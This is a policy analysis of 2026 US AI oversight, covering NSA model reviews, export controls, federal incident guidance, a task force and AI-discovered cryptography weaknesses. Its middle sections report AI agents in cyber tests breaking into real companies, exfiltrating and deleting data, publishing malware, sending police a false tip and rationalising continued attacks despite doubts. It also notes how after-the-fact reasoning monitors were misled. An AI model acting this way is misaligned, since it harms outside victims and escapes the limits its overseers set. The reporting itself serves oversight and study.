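Trump signed the companion memorandum, NSPM-11, on June 5. The order focuses on defending systems and reviewing new models, while the memorandum mostly concerns how the military and intelligence agencies use AI. It directs them to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals" and to ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable and controllable, according to the Congressional Research Service.

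The most important addition for threat detection is a larger role for NSA. Its AI Security Center is to build partnerships in which the government helps willing companies protect their technology. Horizon lists joint red-teaming and shared security research among the possible activities. The partnerships also cover distillation attacks, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and uses the answers to train a cheaper imitation. NSA will also help write a joint strategy for managing AI risks across the national security agencies.

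This work could give NSA a close view of the leading developers. Its staff might help a company secure its data center in January and test the company's next model in March. Under the order, CISA can also see that model, but the memorandum does not give CISA a comparable day-to-day relationship with developers.

The order also gave roles to other agencies. The Director of National Intelligence leads the collection and analysis of intelligence on foreign AI. The Energy Department helps plan for the computing power that national security agencies will need, and the government's personnel office is to create a reserve of vetted outside AI experts. That reserve might help in an emergency, because hiring a specialist and getting them a security clearance can take months.

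### NSA or a civilian evaluator

Some administration officials complained that the order assigned a new group work that the Commerce AI center was already doing, according to the Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times. OpenAI publicly took a similar position on June 3, the day after the signing, when its *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed making the center the federal government's main institution for frontier AI safety.

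Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called the order "an important step forward" in a post quoted in IBM's *White House order creates classified benchmark for advanced AI models*, and acknowledged that the government can see threats and use classified systems that companies cannot. But he objected to the choice of evaluator. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that he told Politico the center already had the sophisticated testing required and close relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic. He also worried that the benchmarking process left companies unsure how much scrutiny they would face from the NSA.

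OpenAI's blueprint goes further than the order in one respect, because it would require developers to submit their most capable models for evaluation before release. But the center could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed a deadline. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a close reading for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) pointed out that such a requirement would bind companies only as far as the center had enough staff to keep up. The center would also develop some of its methods with the companies it was evaluating. OpenAI would clearly find this evaluator easier to accept than an intelligence agency, which is a reason to examine its arguments carefully but doesn't refute them.

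The case for NSA rests on its skill and access. Horizon counts NSA's technical cyber workforce among the deepest in the government, and NSA's director is also responsible for securing classified and military networks. NSA can therefore learn how a model performs against real classified systems, which the center cannot learn from its simulated company networks.

Tests of Mythos suggest how much that matters. AP's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reports a US official's account that the model found flaws in highly sensitive systems within hours, during tests that Anthropic ran with intelligence agencies. Senator Mark Warner had gone further at a hearing on June 11, when he cited NSA's director, General Joshua Rudd, and said that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems". The official was more cautious,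 saying that the model had not necessarily used the flaws to break in within those hours. The government would want the result in either version, and few civilian testers could have obtained it.

One argument that supporters of a civilian evaluator make is openness. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and accountability gaps in Trump's new AI executive order* stressed that NIST and the center are civilian bodies with public-facing work. Outside researchers can find flaws in a test the center publishes, but only people with clearances can notice flaws in NSA's benchmark, and most of them work for the agencies that built it.

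NSA also has two interests that can conflict. It protects American networks, but it gathers intelligence partly by getting into foreign ones, and an unknown flaw in common software is useful for both. Suppose a new model finds a serious flaw in a router used in American hospitals and foreign ministries. Some NSA officials would want it fixed at once, while others might want to use it first. A civilian evaluator wouldn't face that conflict. The clearinghouse offers some protection because Treasury leads it and CISA takes part, but the order does not require NSA to send every flaw there.

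Finally, NSA's expertise suits the threats that prompted the order better than those that might come next. The agency has little obvious advantage in judging whether a model can help someone grow a pathogen. The Commerce AI center already evaluates biological risks, and the Energy Department's laboratories have specialists in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In mid-2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, named the Energy Department as one possible place for such evaluations, according to Horizon.

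Together, these arguments favor giving NSA the secret cyber tests and keeping a civilian evaluator for most other work. The order doesn't forbid this division, and the two offices have reportedly already worked together on evaluations. Senator Budd, who wanted the center to keep publishing, praised NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise" in the same letter. But NSA doesn't seem to expect a narrow role. In late August its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, without saying which companies were taking part in the testing program.

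### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security forced two of the country's most advanced models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market. The bureau acted before the order's classified tests could have existed. According to the Brennan Center, another company had apparently warned the bureau about a loophole in the models' restrictions on finding software flaws.

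The bureau's directive could cover foreign nationals in the United States because export law can treat sharing controlled technology with them as an export. The bureau did not order Anthropic to cut off American users, so a developer with better identity checks than Anthropic's might be able to keep serving Americans under a similar directive.

Anthropic said the government's concern did not justify the restriction. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives also asked the administration to lift it. In a letter that AP described, they said the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". If attackers can get similar help elsewhere, a ban mainly takes a tool away from defenders. Gold reported in July that the White House had also sought to limit the release of OpenAI's latest model, this time by request.

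The directive did not violate the order. The disclaimer in section 3(c) applies only to that section, and section 5 preserves every department's existing legal authority, including Commerce's power to control exports. A developer could therefore complete the voluntary review, hear no objection from NSA or CISA, and still receive an export directive from Commerce the next day.

The order makes this kind of surprise more likely because it does not mention the Bureau of Industry and Security. Commerce takes part in section 3 only through NIST. Under the order, the NSA director can designate a model as covered but cannot stop its release, while the bureau can restrict who can use a model without waiting for NSA's test results. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress consider how the action against Anthropic might affect companies' willingness to comply. The order also does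 not specify whether the bureau will see the test results, which a developer would want to know when deciding whether to submit its next model.

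## AI agents that entered outside systems in 2026, and the joint federal guidance that followed

The classified tests in the June order measure how well a model can attack computers when someone asks it to. Seven weeks after Trump signed the order, developers began disclosing a different problem. During tests, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had entered the systems of real organizations without their permission. Neither CISA nor the Commerce AI center appears to have helped find the intrusions. In October, both joined NSA in publishing advice on how developers should handle such events and whom they should tell.

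### Four intrusions by Anthropic's models

Anthropic's incidents are the best documented. On September 9 the company published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four cases. In each, Anthropic had asked a Claude model, as an exercise, to break into a fictional organization's machine and retrieve hidden information. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were online.

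Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database. An unreleased research model broke into another company's application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

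On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic began the search and stopped all its cyber tests on July 23, and had identified three incidents by the next day. The earliest activity dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months.

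That search missed the fourth incident, an intrusion in January. Anthropic had held a transcript of it all along but did not discover the intrusion until August, about seven months later, while gathering records for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as severe.

Anthropic notified its testing partner, Irregular, and the first three affected organizations on July 27, three days after identifying the incidents. The two organizations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. The public software repository had automatically removed Mythos 5's malicious package after about an hour, but Anthropic learned of that incident only in its July review. The runs in all four incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours of active work, long enough for someone watching live to step in. Anthropic acknowledged that real-time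 monitoring would have helped it find the problem sooner.

Anthropic notified Irregular, the affected organizations, and the team that runs the software repository. In its July 30 account, it did not mention notifying any federal agency. The company may have told officials privately, since it had a testing agreement with the Commerce AI center, but there is no public sign that CISA helped the victims or that the center examined the models' behavior. METR took on the independent investigation, with access to transcripts and Anthropic's employees for an initial eight weeks. The center would have needed Anthropic's consent to see the same material.

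### A first explanation that changed

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, a fault in the model's own behavior. It said the models had mistaken real systems for part of the exercise. By September, the company had changed its assessment, finding that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It regretted relying so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

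Part of the evidence against Mythos 5 came from rerunning the model from various points in the original transcript. When researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence that the environment was real was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer Claude models. Anthropic cautioned that these results might not apply to real systems.

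The company also tested whether its new monitors would have caught the incidents. One type, which reviews a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. The live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught such behavior.

An agency that received a report in July would have learned about a faulty test setup. About six weeks later, it would have needed to know that the developer also blamed the model, because other customers or testers might be using the same model in a correctly configured environment. An early report of this kind of event is therefore not much use unless the developer updates it.

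### Incidents at other developers

CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing. In September the Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. It is unclear who first noticed these intrusions or whether either developer told CISA. There is no record that CISA or the Commerce AI center took part in the response.

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga counted roughly 30 reports of unauthorized actions that the four developers disclosed between July and October. About half involved actions that reached an outside party. The co-founder put the true number at more than 80, based on a personal tally of company reports and documented cases. Mitiga sells security services, so its co-founder benefits commercially if the problem looks large,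 but the list includes delays that should trouble anyone concerned with detection.

The table combines those delays with Anthropic's own dates. They measure different things, so they don't show which company was quickest.

| Incident | Delay | What the delay measures |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion by an early Claude Opus 4.6, January | About seven months | Time until Anthropic found it |
| Earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July | About three months | Time until Anthropic found it |
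| False tip from an Anthropic model to Philadelphia police, July 18 | 72 days | Time until anyone detected it |
| Breach involving Services Australia's Medicare portal | 84 days | Time until OpenAI notified Australia |
| Intrusion by Google's Gemini, May | About four months | Time until Google confirmed it |

On August 4 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet during the institute's cyber testing. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Commerce AI center runs similar tests, often on models without their usual safeguards, so it could face the same problem.

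The TechRadar list of affected parties includes "US State Department forms", but it does not describe a break-in to a federal database. People use online forms to send information to a department, so an agent could submit something false without reaching the records behind the form. The three targets that Anthropic described in July were companies. Mythos did find flaws in classified government systems, but intelligence agencies had agreed to those tests.

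Even so, CISA would have had its clearest role in the State Department example, because only civilian federal agencies already have to report incidents to it (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). But the department could report only what it noticed, and a false entry from an AI agent may look much like one from a person.

### The ten practices

The joint guidance appeared on October 16, after the summer's disclosures, but work on the subject had begun earlier. Following the AI Action Plan, NIST held a workshop on May 14 that more than 400 people attended, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* noted that the agencies also drew on the Commerce AI center's experience testing frontier models.

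NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages. It is meant mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. The right-hand column gives examples of what an organization's managers and staff would do to follow the practices.

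| Stage | Practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls<br>2. Readiness of the organization and its staff | Run drills, define levels of severity, and open a channel for reports from outsiders |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity<br>4. Checking and securing the monitors | Define what each agent is supposed to do |
| Respond | 5. Collecting and analyzing evidence<br>6. Shutting down undesired activity | Have people verify key facts, and check whether similar agents were involved |
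| Recover | 7. Verifying containment before restarting | Write an after-action report and record the remaining risk |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties<br>9. Notifying the government<br>10. Sharing information publicly | Send victims a timeline of what happened |

The technical advice comes down to giving agents no more access than they need, watching them closely and being able to stop them quickly.

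Some of the organizational advice would have helped in the 2026 cases. A channel for outside reports gives a victim that traces strange activity to an AI developer someone there to contact. The evidence practices include keeping the model's weights, its test environment and detailed logs. Without such material, Anthropic could not have rerun the Mythos 5 incident and corrected its first explanation. The Vanguard USA reported that senior leaders should also be satisfied with the risk before a training run or test begins, which gives them a reason to ask whether a test is really cut off from the internet.

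The developer does almost all the work in the first four stages. CISA and the Commerce AI center become involved at the ninth practice, once the developer has detected the incident and decided it is worth reporting.

### What counts as a control incident

In a control incident, one or more AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise limits set by the operator. These limits can be policies, controls or security measures, stated or implied, but they must be meant to define the agent's task or keep humans in charge of it. The incident can happen during development, testing or ordinary use, and it need not affect anyone outside the company.

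An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. Suppose a criminal hides commands in a web page, and an agent reading the page obeys them by sending out a company's customer records. The guidance treats this action as instructed because the criminal directed it, even though the operator never wanted it. The guidance therefore does not count it as a control incident, nor does it count actions caused by a deliberately planted backdoor.

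A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". For example, an agent might start composing an unauthorized message to an outside company but lose its connection before sending it. Near-misses can reveal a weak control before anyone gets hurt, but outsiders are unlikely to learn about them unless the developer chooses to disclose them.

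Four days later, an NSA press release defined control incidents more loosely, as significant actions "with real-world impacts that are outside of the user's intent" (NSA, 2026). That wording could exclude an agent that disables its own monitoring but affects nobody outside the laboratory, which the joint document covers. It could also include the agent that obeyed the criminal's web page, which the joint document excludes. A developer deciding what to report should use the joint document, since all three agencies put their names to it.

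### Two definitions and two kinds of work

The guidance compares a control incident with a cybersecurity incident as 44 U.S.C. 3552 defines it for government agencies. That law covers any event that, without lawful authority, actually or imminently endangers information or an information system, as well as any event that violates the law or certain policies, such as those on security. CISA's planned reporting rule for companies uses a narrower definition.

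A cybersecurity incident is defined by its target, which is a system or its information, and a control incident by its source, which is an AI system. An agent that breaks into another company's network without being instructed to causes both. An agent that moves machinery or makes payments without authorization may cause only a control incident.

This distinction roughly matches the two civilian agencies' skills, since CISA helps attack victims and the Commerce AI center studies models. An event that meets both definitions may require both kinds of work from the government, and someone has to recognize that the victim and the developer are describing the same event.

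Mythos 5's intrusion into a security company's database was a cybersecurity incident under the federal definition. Although it happened during a test, the model entered a real company's systems without lawful authority and put the confidentiality of the company's information at risk.

It was probably a control incident too, although a lawyer could dispute whether it was "uninstructed", because Anthropic had told the model to carry out an attack without prescribing a method or listing which systems were off limits. But the definition includes implied limits, and telling a model that it is in a simulation with no internet access implies that it should attack only simulated systems. Mythos 5's own reasoning supports this interpretation. Early in the run, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution".

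If the guidance had existed at the time, an agency would have needed both the security company's report and Anthropic's to understand the whole incident. The security company might have told CISA about an unknown intruder with stolen login details, while Anthropic would have told the center and NSA about an AI agent that went outside its exercise. CISA could have helped the company secure its accounts, and the center could have asked whether other developers' models had also gone outside their exercises.

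**The false tip to Philadelphia police** is easier to classify as a control incident. It qualifies if nobody told the agent to contact the police, if doing so went beyond its task, and if a false report to law enforcement counts as significant, as it surely should. The guidance lists unauthorized communication with outsiders among its examples.

The false tip to the police was probably not a cybersecurity incident, because nobody appears to have broken into the department's systems. The federal definition might still cover the tip if read literally, because it includes violations of law and of acceptable use policies, and a false tip could be either. But the guidance treats unauthorized communication as an example from outside the cyber domain. The police department would have had no reason to call CISA, which would have had no obvious work to do.

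The table adds two hypothetical cases to these. The last column gives the main federal channel, assuming the people involved have noticed the event.

| Event | Cybersecurity incident? | Control incident? | Federal channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 enters a security company's database | **Yes** | **Probably** | CISA and law enforcement for the break-in; the Commerce AI center and NSA for the model's behavior |
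| An agent sends police a false tip | **Probably not** | **Yes**, if uninstructed | The Commerce AI center and NSA |
| A criminal's hidden commands make an agent send out customer records | **Yes** | **No** | CISA and law enforcement |
| An agent starts an unauthorized message to an outside company, but its connection fails | **Probably not** | **Near-miss** | The Commerce AI center and NSA |

### Whom to tell, and when

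Under the eighth practice, the developer notifies everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including organizations the agent used only to reach its final target. The developer should also give the victims' response teams a timeline and transcripts, according to the National Law Review. A transcript of the agent's actions could save the owner of a hacked network days of work.

Under the ninth practice, a developer first makes any reports required by law, including to CISA and law enforcement, and then voluntarily shares information about control incidents and near-misses with the Commerce AI center and NSA. The voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not only on which systems it compromised. If no law requires a report, as might be true of the false police tip, the developer can go straight to the voluntary one.

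Under the tenth practice, the developer should share details with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible. Reporting should continue throughout an incident. The guidance does not appear to set a deadline in hours or days for voluntary reports, and it does not change legal deadlines.

CISA helped write the document but is not one of the named recipients of voluntary reports on control incidents. The reporting practices, as the National Law Review and The Vanguard USA describe them, also include no instruction for the center or NSA to pass those reports on to CISA. They could do so through the TRAINS Taskforce, but if a developer reported that an agent had almost changed settings at a real water plant, CISA might hear about it only if someone at the center thought to pass it on.

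If an agent escaped from one of the center's own tests, the center would be both responsible for the test and a recipient of the report. As part of a civilian federal agency, it would have to report any resulting cybersecurity incident to CISA. For a control incident that harmed no computer system, it would report to itself and NSA.

### What voluntary reporting leaves uncovered

A developer can ignore the guidance without breaking any law. Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report after incidents like these. Anthropic disclosed its three incidents within a week of finding them, although the publicity was bound to be embarrassing. A company with less money or more to hide might choose differently. Proposals in Congress would require some notices.

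Even a company willing to report has to decide what counts as "significant". The guidance asks each organization to set its own severity criteria and leaves incident severity scores to future work. One developer might report every unauthorized message an agent sends, while another reports only intrusions into outside networks. The center could then receive more reports from the more careful company and wrongly conclude that that company's models were more dangerous.

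Any reporting rule depends on someone noticing the incident. In the cases Anthropic disclosed in July, neither Anthropic nor the victims it reached had noticed anything for weeks or months. An agent's developer may be the victim's only source of warning, and under CISA's planned rule, Anthropic's July 27 notices might have started the 72-hour reporting period.

Mitiga's co-founder made a different complaint in the TechRadar article, that the guidance leaves victims exposed because it does not address them. None of the affected organizations was training or testing an agent when one reached it. The complaint is fair about preparation, since a small company will find little in the document about protecting itself from someone else's agent. But the eighth practice offers more help after an incident than the complaint suggests. If developers followed it, victims would at least learn what had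 happened and get the evidence they needed to repair their systems.

The guidance also gives less attention to companies that buy and use agents. It "may also apply" to them, but most of it assumes that the organization controls the model and can preserve its weights. A bank that rents an agent from a developer usually can't preserve the weights. If the agent makes unauthorized payments, the bank may have the payment records while the developer has the model and its logs. Each would need the other's cooperation to explain the incident, and neither would have to report it to the center.

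Legal risk may discourage some voluntary reports. The National Law Review noted that the guidance does not address legal privilege, the rules that let a company keep some communications with its lawyers out of court. It suggested that companies run incident investigations under a lawyer's direction where appropriate. This could protect a company in a lawsuit but might make it slower to share its findings. The 2015 information-sharing law would probably not protect a report on an incident like the false police tip, which involved no threat to a computer system.

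Lawsuits could also push companies to follow the guidance. The National Law Review expects the recommended practices to become a benchmark for judging whether a company designed and used AI reasonably, even though the guidance is expressly not legal advice. A victim's lawyer could ask why a developer had not monitored its test or warned the victim sooner. Insurers and business customers may ask similar questions before signing a contract. This pressure would probably work best on large American developers with a lot to lose in court.

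MeriTalk reported that NIST plans to continue the work through a group of outside specialists, which could hold workshops and tabletop exercises. NIST also plans to examine how organizations should share technical evidence about AI incidents, and to clarify which duties fall to a model's developer and which to the organizations using it.

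## Late 2026: the White House task force and the AI discoveries in cryptography

On October 4, 2026, President Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of coordinating the government's work on AI, as head of a new task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton came from outside NIST, NSA and CISA, which published their guidance on control incidents twelve days later. Two months after his appointment, he was helping to calm the public after officials disclosed that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the encryption in everyday use.

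### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the group a few days after executives from the leading AI companies visited the White House and signed a voluntary accord to police themselves. According to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and will consult infrastructure operators, AI companies, consumers and religious organizations.

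The White House has released few details, so most public information comes from press accounts of the group's charter. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists three vice chairs: Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, the director of the government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Pentagon head Pete Hegseth are members. David Sacks and former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice take part from outside the government. Nobody on this list comes from the Commerce AI center, CISA or their parent departments, although the list may be incomplete.

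The group has 120 days to send Trump a report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. If the count began on October 4, the report is due on February 1, 2027. The group will also study dangers to sectors including finance, energy, transportation and water. CISA already has a statutory duty to coordinate the protection of those sectors.

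The charter reportedly raises the question of whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around their models' safeguards. CISA's unfinished reporting rule would already cover many serious breaches, such as the theft of a leading developer's model weights. A duty to report attempts to get around safeguards would be new. It would need a high threshold, because users constantly try to jailbreak popular models and no agency could read a report on every attempt. Press accounts of the charter do not identify the agency that would receive the reports.

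Clayton has said he expects the rules for AI to develop through dialogue, and pointed to how the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve handle risk. But unlike the task force, both can punish a firm that stops cooperating. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, told CNN that the task force had no durable strategy authorized by Congress.

### CISA's place in the group

The day after the announcement, Geller (2026) noted in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in the project. Four weeks later, Geller (2026) found in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that public discussion of the group still left CISA out. Experts warned that without the agency, the group could have trouble working with infrastructure operators. That seems right, at least for small operators such as water utilities, which already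 get warnings from CISA.

On November 12 the group discussed two subjects close to CISA's work. According to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, Michael described progress on national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. Members also considered how infrastructure companies could disclose attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences. CISA has spent more than four years on a rule that will require these companies to report attacks, and the 2015 information-sharing law already addresses some of their legal fears. The administration's account of the meeting, as CNA relayed it, did not mention CISA.

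Clayton gained a third job on November 23, when the White House named him acting National Cyber Director. He replaced Sean Cairncross while Trump's nominee, Kirsten Davies, waited for a Senate vote. In MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*, a White House official said that Clayton, as the group's chair, had worked closely with bodies including NSA, Treasury, the National Security Council and the Pentagon's research officials. The official did not mention CISA or any part of the Commerce Department.

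On November 25, the White House said it had waived hiring limits for CISA, which had added more than 200 people in critical roles and expected to add over 400 more, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*. Together, these hires would still fall well short of the nearly 1,000 people CISA had lost.

In early December, no public evidence still showed that CISA had a seat on the task force or a defined role in its work. It may contribute through Homeland Security, one of the departments the task force coordinates with. On December 2, CISA signed a public statement on cryptography with NSA and the National Cyber Director's office, which Clayton was running by then.

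### The Commerce AI center's informal line to the White House

Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the center's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which the news agency did not identify.

An informal arrangement is hard for outsiders to check. If the Commerce Secretary ordered the center in writing to withhold a finding, Congress could demand to see the order. A White House aide could make the same request by phone, which might leave no record, and a center without a permanent director would find it hard to refuse. Critics fear that officials could use this informal influence to soften the center's findings. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the AP that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts would make policy in this field.

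Amos Toh of the Brennan Center argues that putting Clayton and Michael in charge helps the administration treat model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy, at the expense of privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. CAISI has published nothing since June and has not explained why, which gives the critics some support.

Others argue that closeness to Trump could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The export controls of June 2026 support the point about prominence, since the center's tests seem to have had little influence on them. Weekly contact with the White House would give the center a better chance of being heard in time. There was no public sign of extra money by early December. If the center could publish its findings again, as Senator Budd has asked, it could keep its access to the White House and outsiders could still check whether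 anyone had softened the results.

Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked what role government testing plays if the largest AI companies also set up their own evaluations or hire outside evaluators. His question became more pressing on December 3, when the task force met six companies that had signed the September accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor model safety by December 31. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, and their boards will aim to have independent committees review compliance by that date.

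Some of these controls are meant to stop models from unexpectedly getting into outside systems, as several did during tests in 2026. In CNA's summary of the White House's account, the center had no role in checking these controls.

### A published attack on new encryption

Much of the encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve. RSA, a method from the 1970s, relies on the difficulty of finding the two large prime numbers that someone has multiplied together. Elliptic-curve cryptography, also widely used, relies on a problem about points on a curve. A large enough quantum computer could solve both, so NIST has approved replacements known as post-quantum cryptography. Some use lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

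On November 30, Anthropic disclosed that an AI model had found a theoretical way for a quantum computer to attack the mathematics behind two of NIST's new standards, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the company had shown the results to the US government and a panel of outside cryptographers before publishing them. Anthropic said the work had no practical consequences for today's security systems but did "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices".

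NIST (2026) responded on December 3 that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It told organizations to "aggressively accelerate" their move to those standards, starting with their most critical systems. NIST was the right agency to respond because it sets the standards, and experts could compare its conclusion with Anthropic's published papers.

### The weaknesses that the companies kept secret

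Anthropic (2026) confirmed the more serious discoveries, which were not in those papers, in a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5. While testing unreleased models "in recent months," each company's researchers had independently discovered that some of the internet's cryptography is weaker than experts had believed. Because the problem lies in the mathematics itself, an ordinary bug fix won't remove it, and organizations will mostly have to change to different algorithms. The companies said that the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public.

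The companies also said that they had promptly told the government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) traced these private talks back to the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told NSA and the Commerce AI center that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei's article appears to be the only public account that describes the center as having any role.

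Officials have not named the affected algorithms. The security researcher Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, collected the available clues:

- Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, said the government's warning was serious and that his company had been briefed. He advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic curves were affected.
- Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used encryption software, studied which algorithms NSA had told operators to remove. He inferred that the discovery might be an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer.
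- The cryptographer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considered reliable that one of those curves, P-256, was "broken". Cryptographers can use that word for an attack that is faster than expected but still far too expensive to carry out.

This is inference and hearsay, but all of it points toward elliptic curves. An attack that ran on ordinary computers would undermine the government's timetable, which is based largely on guesses about when quantum computers will be ready. In June 2026, Trump gave agencies until 2035 to finish changing their encryption, with earlier deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to convert their own systems by mid-2027.

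### The request for a pause

The New York Times reported that NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research, according to AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). NSA did not immediately respond to AFP's questions. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, which summarizes other press reports, describes a narrower request that would limit such research to small, defined teams coordinating closely with NSA. VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether every company had paused.

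Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work and use it to break encryption. In response, the companies restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and kept their methods secret. But their December 5 statement announced no pause, and AFP took it as a sign that the research was continuing. The companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

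Pausing the research in the United States would keep spies from stealing attacks that nobody has developed yet. But if a Chinese laboratory is only a few months behind, a pause would also leave defenders less time to replace their encryption. Having small teams work with NSA would address the risk of theft without stopping the research.

None of these reports describes the request as a legal order. But VandeHei found that NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compared this to "a secret regulatory regime". If he is right, the review that Trump called voluntary in his June order has become harder to refuse in practice, and developers have no published rules on what NSA will accept.

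### Mixed warnings to the public

On December 2, NSA urged the owners of national security systems, such as military and classified networks, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It called the recent discoveries, together with quantum computing, "a significant threat", according to WSOC-TV's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*. In a joint statement the same day, NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office said AI advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography in question.

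The two messages are compatible. NSA warned that adversaries already collect encrypted information, hoping to read it later, so a document that must stay secret for ten years may be at risk today even if nobody can decrypt it yet. But many readers didn't know which message to believe. Matishak and Martin noted that NSA told operators to find and remove several kinds of encryption, including some widely used by websites and cryptocurrencies, without saying that anyone had weakened them. None of those methods had been approved for national security systems.

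*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged that week and that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge the danger. A US official told Caputo and colleagues that "bank accounts are not being drained". Experts urged calm and saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, according to *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026). On December 5 the White House circulated the companies' joint statement and one from Clayton, who called cooperation between the companies and the government essential to national security.

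Ollie Whitehouse of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had already been more direct, confirming that there was a discovery and that it was new and valid, HeadTopics reported. Soghoian found NIST's silence on this point especially unhelpful because NIST is responsible for the civilian standards. NIST's December 3 statement seemed to cover only Anthropic's published research and did not name any algorithm that people should stop using. NIST did promise a faster timetable for retiring older encryption.

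### What CISA and the center did

CISA's visible contribution was signing and publishing the joint statement. In it, the three agencies promised to work more closely with infrastructure companies and help them get the information they need to upgrade. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* noted that the agencies gave no specific timelines or technical requirements. The public record does not show when CISA learned of the discoveries or whether its staff saw the technical details.

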